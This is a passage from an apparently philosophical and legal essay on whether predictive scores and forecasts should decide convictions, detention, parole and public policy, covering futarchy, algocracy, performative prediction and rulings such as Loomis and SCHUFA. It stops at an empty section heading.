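This seems the best reason not to convict on a forecast, since it applies even if the forecast is more accurate than a witness. However, Enoch and colleagues accept that a man with no record gains a reason to avoid getting one, and that evidence of motive raises a similar problem, although courts use it. If a person's decision not to offend means that no crime occurs, he will not be tried, whatever his score. The argument is therefore strongest where someone will commit the crime anyway and the police then look for the most likely culprit.

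### Knowledge and errors that need explaining

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that legal proof requires knowledge, a connection that Enoch and colleagues consider irrelevant to the law. On her account, a criminal court must know that the defendant is guilty, while a civil court must know that he is probably liable. Knowing requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, including the possibility that this defendant is an exception to the statistics. A system with 99% precision can't rule that out, since one in every 100 people it names is an exception.

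The difficulty is deciding which alternatives are relevant. An eyewitness may also be mistaken, but courts usually ignore this possibility unless someone gives a reason to take it seriously. A published error rate gives the defence such a reason in every case. If an error rate is enough to prevent knowledge, a court might find it easier to "know" something from an untested system, which would be a bad reason to prefer that system.

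Smith's own proposal is *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says she saw Joe steal a television and he did not, her false statement needs an explanation, such as that she lied, misremembered or mistook someone else for him. If the only evidence is that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, Joe may be the one person who paid, and that would need no further explanation. Smith would require both normic support and a high enough probability for a verdict.

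A forecasting system seems to fail this condition. If it flags a man because people with his history usually offend, and he turns out to be innocent, he is just one of those who didn't. Whether a detection system meets the condition depends on how its errors arise. A false face match may have an explanation, such as a damaged camera, or two people may just happen to look alike. Smith does not think that evidence becomes purely statistical just because it has a known error rate. He suggests that a Hertz logo on a vehicle may normically support the claim that Hertz owns it, even though someone has counted the exceptions.

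Smith leaves open whether courts ought to care about normic support or merely behave as if they did. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann develops a counterexample to Smith's account and concludes that normic support cannot explain the reluctance to rely on bare statistics.

### The view that only probability matters

Another response is to accept the statistics and reject the intuition. Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, argue that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. This broader approach remains a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further and calls the concept of knowledge a relic that distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence.

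The arithmetic supports convicting on predictive evidence with 99% precision. Under the traditional maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a wrongful conviction is about ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a wrongful conviction is c times as bad, the probability of guilt needed to convict is c / (1 + c), which here is 10/11, or 91%. To reject evidence with 99% precision on these grounds, a court would have to consider a wrongful conviction more than 99 times as bad, and it would then also have to stop convicting on most eyewitness testimony. If witnesses are right 90% of the time, 100 convictions on their word include ten innocent people, compared with one if the court relies on the predictive system.

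Opponents sometimes reply that if prosecutors charged everyone at a stadium where only ten of 1,000 people had paid, the court would certainly convict ten innocent people. Enoch and Fisher answer that any working criminal justice system is almost certain to convict some innocent people. They add that the intuition remains when 999 people have fled and the police can charge only one.

Probabilism is hard to beat as an account of a single verdict, but it doesn't follow that courts should adopt a rule of convicting on forecasts. A probabilist can accept everything Enoch and colleagues say about incentives, because they are discussing how the rule would change people's behaviour, which the probability of guilt in one case does not measure.

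### A match in a DNA database

The hardest case for all these theories is the *cold hit*, in which police search a database for DNA found at a crime scene and match it to someone with no other known connection to the crime. Smith cites convictions in Tennessee, Ohio and California that rested on little or nothing besides such a match.

The strength of such a match depends on how many other people could have left the sample. Suppose 10 million others could have, each as likely as the suspect before the test, and the chance of a coincidental match is one in a million. About ten of them would match too, so the probability that the suspect left the sample is only about 9%. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, the probability rises to 99%, the same as in the prison yard.

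Many people would convict on the DNA match but not on the prison-yard figure. Enoch and colleagues can explain this difference. If the suspect had not committed the crime, his DNA would probably not have been there, so the evidence is sensitive. Convicting on it also preserves the incentive to obey the law, because people can hardly ever know in advance that a sample from a future crime scene will match theirs. Under Smith's standard, however, a cold hit alone would not be enough, because an innocent person could match by pure chance, with nothing further to explain. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if this is right, virtually no evidence used at trial provides normic support.

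Smith admits that the conflict could count against his standard as easily as against the convictions. For predictive systems, the case suggests that the source of the 99% matters more than the fact that it is a statistic. DNA connects a person to the scene, which his age and criminal record cannot do.

### Punishing before the act

Christopher New argued in the 1990s that it might sometimes be desirable to punish someone before he commits a crime, if we could be reasonably certain that he was going to commit it. As Lake summarises him, New regards the insistence on waiting until after the crime as a baseless bias about time. For example, if a driver were certain to break the speed limit tomorrow and then leave the country for good, the police could, on New's view, have reason to fine him today.

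The example works only if the driver still commits the offence after he is punished. If the police jail him and he never speeds, they have punished him for an offence that nobody committed. Locking people up to stop their predicted crimes is therefore prevention, which needs a different justification from punishment.

Saul Smilansky turned New's idea into an objection to *compatibilism*, the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, sets out his argument in roughly these steps:

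1. Assume that determinism is true and that we can predict everything people will do.
2. We know that someone will commit a crime next week. According to compatibilists, he will do it of his own free will and will deserve punishment.
3. There is no point in waiting in case he changes his mind, because we know that he won't.
4. Compatibilists therefore have no strong objection in principle to punishing him now.

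Punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed is abhorrent to common sense, so Smilansky concludes in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) that compatibilism is much more radical than its supporters admit. Libertarians about free will, who think free acts cannot be determined in advance, can say that the person might still decide not to commit the crime.

Beebee replies that common sense is less hostile to acting on foreknowledge than Smilansky supposes. Some laws can plausibly be read as letting prosecutors act on reasonable beliefs about what will happen if they don't intervene. She adds that even if Smilansky were right about common sense, he would not have shown that determinism makes a moral difference to anything. Lake argues in *Compatibilist Objections To Prepunishment* that libertarians face the same problem, and points towards a solution that both sides could use.

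The most obvious objection to punishing someone on a prediction is that a person who has not yet committed a crime is innocent of it. Smilansky says that compatibilists can't use this objection, since for them the delay is only a matter of timing. Robinson, in *A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment* (2010), thinks this claim is the biggest weakness in Smilansky's argument, and it does look weak. Punishing someone for a crime treats him as guilty of it, and nobody is guilty of a crime before committing it. A compatibilist can say this without claiming that the future is open, just as we can say that someone who will certainly earn a degree next year does not have one now.

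A real system would also fall short of Smilansky's first assumption, since with 99% precision, one in 100 of the people punished would never have offended. Punishing people in advance would weaken their incentive to obey the law, because a driver who has already paid a fine for speeding tomorrow has less reason to slow down.

### Preventive detention and quarantine

Health authorities sometimes quarantine people who have been near an infectious disease, though nobody thinks they deserve it. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Douglas (2019) compares this with detaining offenders who have already served all the punishment that can be justified. Both measures restrict undeserving people's movement and association to protect others. Preventive detention attracts far more criticism, but Douglas challenges the view that it is always morally worse in at least one respect.

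Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who deny that anyone deserves punishment simply for having done wrong, model criminal justice on quarantine. They accept that this model might permit detaining someone who has never offended if the predicted violence would be serious and highly likely, and if neither monitoring nor treatment would prevent it.

Detaining someone on a prediction differs from quarantine because a predicted offender still has to choose to offend, while a virus spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, so the state has a reason to try persuasion, help or supervision first. Quarantine also usually ends after a known number of days or a negative test. A man whose score depends on his past convictions has no equivalent of a negative test, because those convictions will never disappear.

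Anyone who justifies detention on a prediction by comparing it to quarantine should accept the limits that make quarantine tolerable. The predicted harm must be grave, and milder measures must be inadequate. Detention must have a fixed end date and frequent reviews at which new evidence can lead to release. An independent body must check the system's error rate, and the detained person must be able to challenge both the inputs and the score. The conditions should not resemble prison, since the purpose is to separate people and not to punish them, and many existing forms of detention would fail this requirement.

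Compensation follows from the same reasoning, because the person bears a burden for everyone else's safety. It would have to go to every detainee, since nobody can tell which of them would have offended. Suppose a county detains 100 people for 30 days, pays each of them $150 a day, and prevents 20 violent offences by doing so. The payments come to $450,000, or $22,500 per offence prevented. If the county considers that too much to pay, it is hard to see why the detainees should bear a similar loss of wages and liberty.

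### From suspicion to parole

Forecasts have their widest legitimate use before anyone is accused. Enoch and colleagues note that some decisions to allocate resources using statistics do not seem suspicious even at first sight, and choosing which accounts an auditor should read is plausibly one of them. Searches and arrests need more justification because they burden people who may have done nothing wrong. If police search everyone with a high score, those people also have less to gain from obeying the law.

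Bail decisions concern the future, so the puzzle about verdicts does not arise directly. But a defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, and detaining him because of his score is a preventive measure, so the limits on quarantine should apply in full. In Calaveras County, even defendants with the top new-arrest score have little more than a 50% chance of arrest, and many of those arrests may be for minor offences. That risk could justify reminders or supervision, but on this reasoning it is far too low to justify detention.

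A forecast alone should not be enough to convict someone, however precise it is. There is a much better case for relying on a detection system whose output depends on what the defendant did, especially alongside other evidence. Probabilists would object to this distinction, with some justification, if it led to more convictions of innocent people. The incentive argument is the strongest reply, but how much deterrence a court would lose by convicting on forecasts is an empirical question.

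Once a court has established guilt, the objection to using statistics weakens. Courts tend to admit character evidence at sentencing while excluding it as proof of guilt, and Enoch and colleagues suggest that incentives may help explain the difference, since the trial may matter more for deterrence. A judge could use a forecast to choose between prison and probation when the offence deserves either. Extra years for predicted crimes would exceed what the offender deserves for the crime already committed, and would need the same justification as preventive detention.

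A parole board can more easily justify using a forecast, because the prisoner is still serving a sentence that a court imposed for a proven crime. If the board refuses release, he serves more of that sentence, but no longer than the court imposed. Any detention after the sentence ends falls under Douglas's definition and should meet the conditions for quarantine. Even during the sentence, a score based only on age at first arrest and past convictions gives a prisoner no reason to take a course or stop fighting, because neither would change it. A board that wants to encourage these changes has to use a score that includes them or count them separately in its decision.

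## Political arguments about letting accurate forecasts decide policy

Governments have to predict what their policies will do, such as whether a tax cut will create jobs. If some people or systems predict this much better than voters and ministers do, letting the worse forecasters decide seems wasteful and perhaps unjust. Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*.

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing an electorate with a jury. A jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence wrongs him even if he is guilty. Voters also have great power over other people, and since one vote hardly ever changes a result, few have much reason to study the issues. Brennan concludes that citizens have a claim to competent government and that a country should keep democracy only if no other system would give better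 results.

He discusses several alternatives, such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge. One of them is a predictive system. Everyone states their political preferences, takes a quiz on basic political facts, and gives details such as income and race. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if everyone had done well on the quiz, and the government acts on that estimate. Nobody can check the estimate, because the fully informed electorate never votes, whereas a court can check a risk score by seeing who misses a hearing.

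### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that informed people knew to be bad. He would not put experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the best informed. Under futarchy, his proposed system, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people betting in markets predict which policies will raise it.

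Suppose a country has to choose between a rail network and a childcare subsidy.

1. The representatives define a welfare index from 0 to 100. An agency will publish its value in ten years.
2. Two markets open, one for each policy. In both, a contract will pay $1 for every point of the index, but all trades in a market are void if the government does not adopt that market's policy.
3. Contracts in the rail market start at $60. A trader who expects an index of 64 with the rail network buys some, which pushes the price up. A trader who expects 58 sells.
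4. On the day of the decision, the price is $63 in the rail market and $61 in the childcare market. The government builds the rail network, and everyone who traded in the childcare market gets a refund.
5. Ten years later the index is 66, and a trader who bought at $60 has made $6 per contract.

Hanson's own version compares adopting a proposal with not adopting it, and the proposal becomes law if the prices clearly favour adoption.

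He trusts such prices mainly because anyone who spots a wrong one can make money by correcting it, while people who overrate their knowledge lose money and eventually stop betting. He notes that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, and that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Traders in those markets could learn from their mistakes because the races were run and the company counted its sales. But in the childcare example, nobody ever finds out what the index would have been with the subsidy.

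Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, argues that anyone who recommends policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from betting markets. That is a fair challenge, but a correlation found by regression may not be causal, and futarchy's critics think that markets have the same weakness.

### What a conditional price shows

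The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that a price in such a market is an estimate of welfare *given that* the government adopts a policy, which can differ greatly from the effect *of* adopting it. Suppose a stimulus package always adds 2 points to the index, which would otherwise be 70 in normal times and 50 in a recession. Ministers see economic data before anyone else and adopt the package only when a recession is coming. Traders who know this will pay $52 for contracts that depend on the package and $70 for contracts that depend on its absence, so the package appears to lower the index by 18 points even though it raises it by 2.

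A government could take the choice away from ministers by promising to follow market prices. Dynomight argues that this would not solve the problem, and gives an example with two coins. One is an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People trade contracts on each coin, and an organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price when trading closes. Each contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are void.

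Traders should pay almost $1 for a contract on the trick coin if they expect to learn before trading closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the contract pays $1, and if it always lands tails, the contract's price collapses and they get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders priced the trick coin far above the ordinary one.

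Those early prices do no harm if the organiser waits until everyone knows the truth, because the price is then right, but an organiser who decides sooner may choose badly. Suppose the organiser is equally likely to flip a coin first or to reveal the truth first, and that the trick coin has a chance q of being the heads kind. If the flip comes first, a contract bought at price x pays q on average. If the truth comes first, the contract is worth q + (1 − q)x on average, because the buyer gets x back if the coin is the tails kind. The price x should equal the average of these two amounts, which gives x = 2q / (1 + q). A contract on a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would therefore sell for 62 cents, more than a contract on the better coin, and the organiser might well flip the trick coin. A risky policy could be chosen in the same way if traders expected a refund whenever bad news about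 it arrived before the decision.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in these examples but replies that this happens only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would prevent this by letting people with inside information trade, and by announcing each decision just before making it. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, each round of trading could include "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that serious distortion is rare.

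His reply works when a decision has a fixed date and involves no secret information. But governments often decide during a crisis, using intelligence they can't share, and an official who is allowed to trade on inside information also gains a financial interest in the decision. Hanson also mentions using prices that depend on random decisions. If a lottery settles 5% of choices and only bets on those choices count, traders have no reason to think that a policy's adoption is a sign of anything else. But the country must then sometimes adopt the policy that looks worse, and 95% of bets end in a refund, which gives traders much less reason to do research.

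Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can remove the problem as long as bets are void when the price is below some threshold. A trader's winnings do not depend on what would happen in the void cases, so her beliefs about those cases do not affect her bids, even though the cases matter to the policy's true expected effect. Dynomight would still use these markets, but would treat them as one piece of evidence and read them as sceptically as any correlation.

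Traders may also have motives other than accuracy. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how, in markets that decide on proposals affecting a digital asset's value, proposers can raise the price that favours adoption without creating matching value for the asset's holders. Its remedies include human reviewers who screen proposals, so such a system would still need officials with discretion.

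### Being right and being in charge

Even a perfect forecaster might have no right to rule. David Estlund makes this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), asking the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what you eat. Raz's account gives more support to rule by experts, because it holds that an authority gains legitimacy by helping people act on reasons they already have.

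Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the case for epistocracy that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what the good outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the power.
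4. Authority should therefore be concentrated in their hands.

Estlund disputes the third step. He holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, which excludes crazy or vicious ones. People with reasonable views disagree deeply about who is wise. Even if they agreed that educated people know more, they could suspect that the educated share unidentified biases that would do more harm than their knowledge would do good. Competence still matters to Estlund, who thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would.

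Brennan answers that he need not show that anyone deserves to be boss, only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others. You can take a drunk driver's keys without proving that you should be everyone's chauffeur. But someone still has to govern, and under Brennan's reform those who keep their votes would rule those who lose them, so their power still needs to be justified.

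Critics can also use the requirement against democracy, because a reasonable person might object to living under the choices of an ignorant majority. Estlund would reply that equal votes do not rank anyone above anyone else and so need less justification than unequal ones. This gives democracy an advantage, but probably not one that would outweigh very large differences in results. The outcome also depends on who counts as qualified to object, since a strict test leaves few objections to block epistocracy, while a loose one allows so many that hardly any government would meet the requirement.

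Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another critic, objects to Estlund's picture of a permanent elite that is better at everything. As Danaher reports, he points out that a group may know more about only a few decisions, or for a limited time. The point applies to predictive systems, which are usually better only at narrow tasks. Reasonable people who could never agree on who is wise might agree that one source has forecast unemployment better than another for 20 years, because they can look up the figures. Estlund's objection is therefore weaker against relying on that source's unemployment forecasts, but just as strong against letting the source decide how much inflation to accept in exchange for more jobs.

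### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher extends Estlund's worry from people to machines. He uses *algocracy* to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He is more troubled by opacity than by hidden data collection, the subject of much of the public debate. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

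Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item on any free shelf, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without directions from the system. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand more than the purpose of a system that exercises power over them. If a tax agency uses an algorithm to select likely evaders, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they do not need every technical detail.

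The premise about understanding is true of some systems and not others. Anyone can read the PSA's nine factors, which are probably easier to understand than a judge's unexplained impression of a defendant. The argument is stronger against complex machine-learning models, and may be stronger against futarchy too. Anyone with money can bet, but a price of $63 combines thousands of trades and comes with no reasons that a citizen could dispute.

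Danaher doesn't want governments simply to abandon such systems, because they can make better predictions and may reduce human bias. He considers four ways to keep their benefits without shutting people out:

- **Human review.** Reviewers may be unable to understand the system. If only experts can, power passes to them, and epistocracy replaces algocracy.
- **Enhancing people's minds**, for example with drugs or implants. Modest improvements might reduce inequality between citizens and experts, but no human would be able to follow a process that uses billions of data points.
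- **Letting citizens watch the authorities**, with cameras and other recording devices. This produces more data but does not help anyone understand how an algorithm reached its result.
- **Giving everyone an AI assistant.** Most people would depend on others to build the assistant, and they might follow its advice without understanding any more than before. Danaher also considers merging minds with machines, which he finds highly speculative.

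Danaher thinks the most promising option is to combine legally required review with human enhancement, but he doubts the technology will arrive in time. He may be asking too much of each citizen, since people already live under tax codes and drug regulations they could not explain, and rely on courts, journalists and opposition parties to find faults in them. Danaher replies that this dependence is a compromise we should overcome if we can.

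*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the central step in his argument. It argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. That seems closer to the truth. If a welfare agency stops a family's payments and nobody can tell them why, they can't appeal effectively, which is a serious wrong. But it is hard to say who is wronged when an equally opaque model predicts how many snowploughs a city will need in January.

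### Can people keep the values and leave the facts to the predictor?

A natural compromise is to let citizens choose the goals and use the best predictor to decide how to reach them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines two jobs, aggregating values and aggregating information, and that he wants to reform only the second. But before anyone can forecast which policies will achieve a goal such as "a better life for everyone," someone must define it as a quantity to be measured on a specific date.

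Suppose everyone accepts the same forecasts for two policies. A tax cut will bring gains of $100 million a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. A school programme will cost $50 million a year for ten years and then bring gains of $150 million a year for the next 20.

| Target set by the legislature | Tax cut | School programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 10 years | $1,000m | −$500m |
| Total over 30 years | $1,000m | $2,500m |
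| Total over 30 years, discounted by 3% a year | $853m | $1,234m |
| Total over 30 years, discounted by 7% a year | $702m | $457m |

Which policy is better depends on the time horizon and the discount rate, and the discount rate is partly a judgement about how much future people's interests should count. More accurate forecasts would not settle which horizon or rate to use.

The choice of what to measure has similar effects. A legislature that wants less crime might use arrests as its target because the police already count them, but the police could then meet the target by making fewer arrests. Hanson suggests that GDP may be good enough to start with and that representatives could add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. They would still have to decide how much more inequality to accept for an extra year of life expectancy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on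 Beliefs?* he allows the definition of welfare to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The definition could therefore cover rights, but if each case of torture subtracts a fixed amount from the index, a large enough economic gain will outweigh it.

A country must also decide how much weight to give errors. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of raising the index by 5 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 30. The expected gain is 1.5 points, so Hanson's rule could make it law. A cautious country might refuse, especially if it could not reverse the policy. The representatives could build this caution into the index by making large losses count for more, but they would have to think of it in advance and agree on how much more.

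Futarchy leaves all these choices to elected politicians, so they do not refute it, but they do make the politicians' task harder than it first appears. In ordinary politics, a parliament can reject a policy that has an unforeseen and repugnant side effect without saying exactly what the side effect is worth. Under a binding rule, that policy becomes law unless the definition of welfare already counts the side effect heavily enough. If the same forecast were only advisory, the parliament could discover what it cares about by considering the options.

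### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. Other forecasts can make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

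In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them and change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, proved that a public forecast can account for its own influence and still come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the idea as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the outcome, and R describes how people react. The forecaster needs a value of P for which R(P) = P.

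Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast showed a tie, but each point the forecast gives her above 50% lowers her share by half a point because some of her supporters stay at home. If the forecast were 60%, she would get 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would turn out to be accurate.

A self-consistent forecast, meaning one that equals the result it leads to, must exist whenever the result has fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. At a forecast of 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. Simon and others used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

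The proof doesn't give a method for finding the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data. Outcomes also often jump when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 50%, and the help reduces a student's risk from 60% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% leads to a risk of 20%, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 60%, so no forecast can be correct.

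*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that algorithms can deal with such jumps efficiently if they are allowed to randomise. At this school, the system could forecast exactly 50% for three-quarters of such students and slightly more for the rest. Only the second group would get help, so the average drop-out rate would be 50%, almost exactly as forecast. But this would be a terrible policy, because helping everyone would reduce the rate to 20%.

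Institutions often respond to changing outcomes by retraining their systems on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two possible goals of retraining. A *stable* prediction has the lowest error of any available prediction on the outcomes it helps to produce, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An *optimal* prediction has the lowest error when each available prediction is judged by the outcomes it would itself produce.

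Their mathematical example, adapted to parole, shows the difference. Suppose a high forecast of return to prison leads to closer supervision, which catches more rule breaches. For one group of parolees, the chance of returning is 65% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the system starts with a forecast of 65%, about 69% return. Retraining raises the forecast to 69%, and slightly more return. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 70%, where it matches the outcome.

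| | Forecast | Share who return to prison | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal forecast is too high by 7.5 percentage points, yet it has the lower error. Using it sends more people back to prison, which makes the outcome more one-sided and easier to predict. In a group of 1,000 parolees, 25 more people return to prison for a tiny improvement in accuracy.

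If a parole board rewarded its supplier only for accuracy, the supplier would have a reason to prefer the forecast of 80%. Perdomo notes that designers can instead choose an objective that favours good outcomes, but the board would then have to decide which outcomes are good and how much accuracy to give up for them. The system would also no longer be a neutral source of facts, because it would select its forecasts partly for their effects on people.

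When officials control the response, they can avoid part of the problem by asking for a separate forecast for each option. An epidemic model might predict 50,000 deaths without restrictions and 10,000 with them. If the government imposes restrictions and 11,000 people die, the second forecast was nearly right. The death toll does not test the first forecast, so the government still lacks direct evidence of how many lives the restrictions saved.

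## Statutes, court rulings and evidence rules on machine predictions

Philosophers still disagree about how much power a prediction should have, but legislators and judges have had to decide. The resulting legal texts are good evidence of which roles an official may lawfully give a predictive system but poor evidence of its role in practice, because a judge who signs every recommendation unread leaves much the same record as one who thinks each case through and agrees.

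### A score that may inform a sentence but not determine it

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. In the report, the state's corrections department cautioned that such scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still offered all three scores as factors in the sentence. The judge cited them alongside the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

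Loomis argued that this violated due process, his constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check a secret formula, the score described a group and not him, and it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women. They partly addressed his other two objections by limiting how trial judges may use a score.

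A judge in Wisconsin may consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and when setting the terms of that supervision. The judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

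Every report with COMPAS scores must now warn judges in writing that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The report must also state that the tool was intended for the corrections department, not the sentencing courts, and that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin. The justices expected this last warning to change once someone had validated it there.

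The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. Suppose two men are due to go to prison for the same offence. One has a low score, so the judge diverts him to a treatment programme. The other has a high score and goes to prison. On the court's account, the score did not determine that the second man would go to prison, but he might have been diverted too if he had had the first man's score.

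The requirement of independent support is also weaker than it looks. The trial judge relied on Loomis's criminal history and his failures under supervision, and said the COMPAS scores reinforced that assessment. But the scores are based largely on criminal history, so much of the supposedly independent support came from the same record as the scores.

Loomis's sentence was upheld because the trial judge said, after Loomis challenged it, that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. Whether the outcome would have been different is the right question, but the judge was assessing his own contested decision, and people do not always know what influenced them.

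Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, meaning depend on it for the sentence. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that lawyers on both sides had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues still refused a brief from its maker, Northpointe, even though "the court needed all the help it could get." The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

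### When a score is itself a decision

European law starts from the decisive role and restricts it. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, for explicit consent, and for national laws that include suitable safeguards. A government can therefore give a system the decisive role, but it needs a statute to do so. (Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule.)

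An obvious way around Article 22 is to put a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

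The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

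I think this is a better test than the one in Loomis's case because it depends on what usually happens after a low score, not on what the decision-maker says about it afterwards. Anyone with the records can check what happened by counting refusals.

 

The ruling leaves much open because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on the referring court's description of how lenders behave, and the judges set no figure for "strongly". The ruling would seem to cover a welfare office that buys fraud scores and stops payments in nearly every flagged case, but probably not one that only opens inquiries and closes most of them without action.

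### Trade secrets and the right to challenge a score

Loomis could check the facts that went into his scores, but not the formula that combined them. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this enough, since he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other information showed the scores to be inaccurate. The justices added that the trial judge had seen the same report. That treated the two equally, but it also meant that nobody in the courtroom knew how the scores were calculated. If Loomis had shown that he had nine earlier arrests rather than 12, neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether his risk level should drop.

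In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right of people in the EU to an explanation of automated decisions. It ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In the case before it, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, but the information the customer then obtained suggested very good credit.

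To satisfy this duty, the company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how far different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

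This kind of explanation is easy to give for a published points formula. With the Public Safety Assessment's violence table, a defendant can see whether he would have been flagged without a pending charge. In a model that combines hundreds of variables, the effect of changing one may depend on all the others, so a short explanation will be true only of that defendant's case, though that is the case he wants to challenge.

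An explanation does not show that a score is accurate. A company could clearly explain that it lowers people's scores for living in a certain postcode, even if the postcode predicted nothing. A single customer or defendant rarely has the data to check.

### Bans, duties and human involvement

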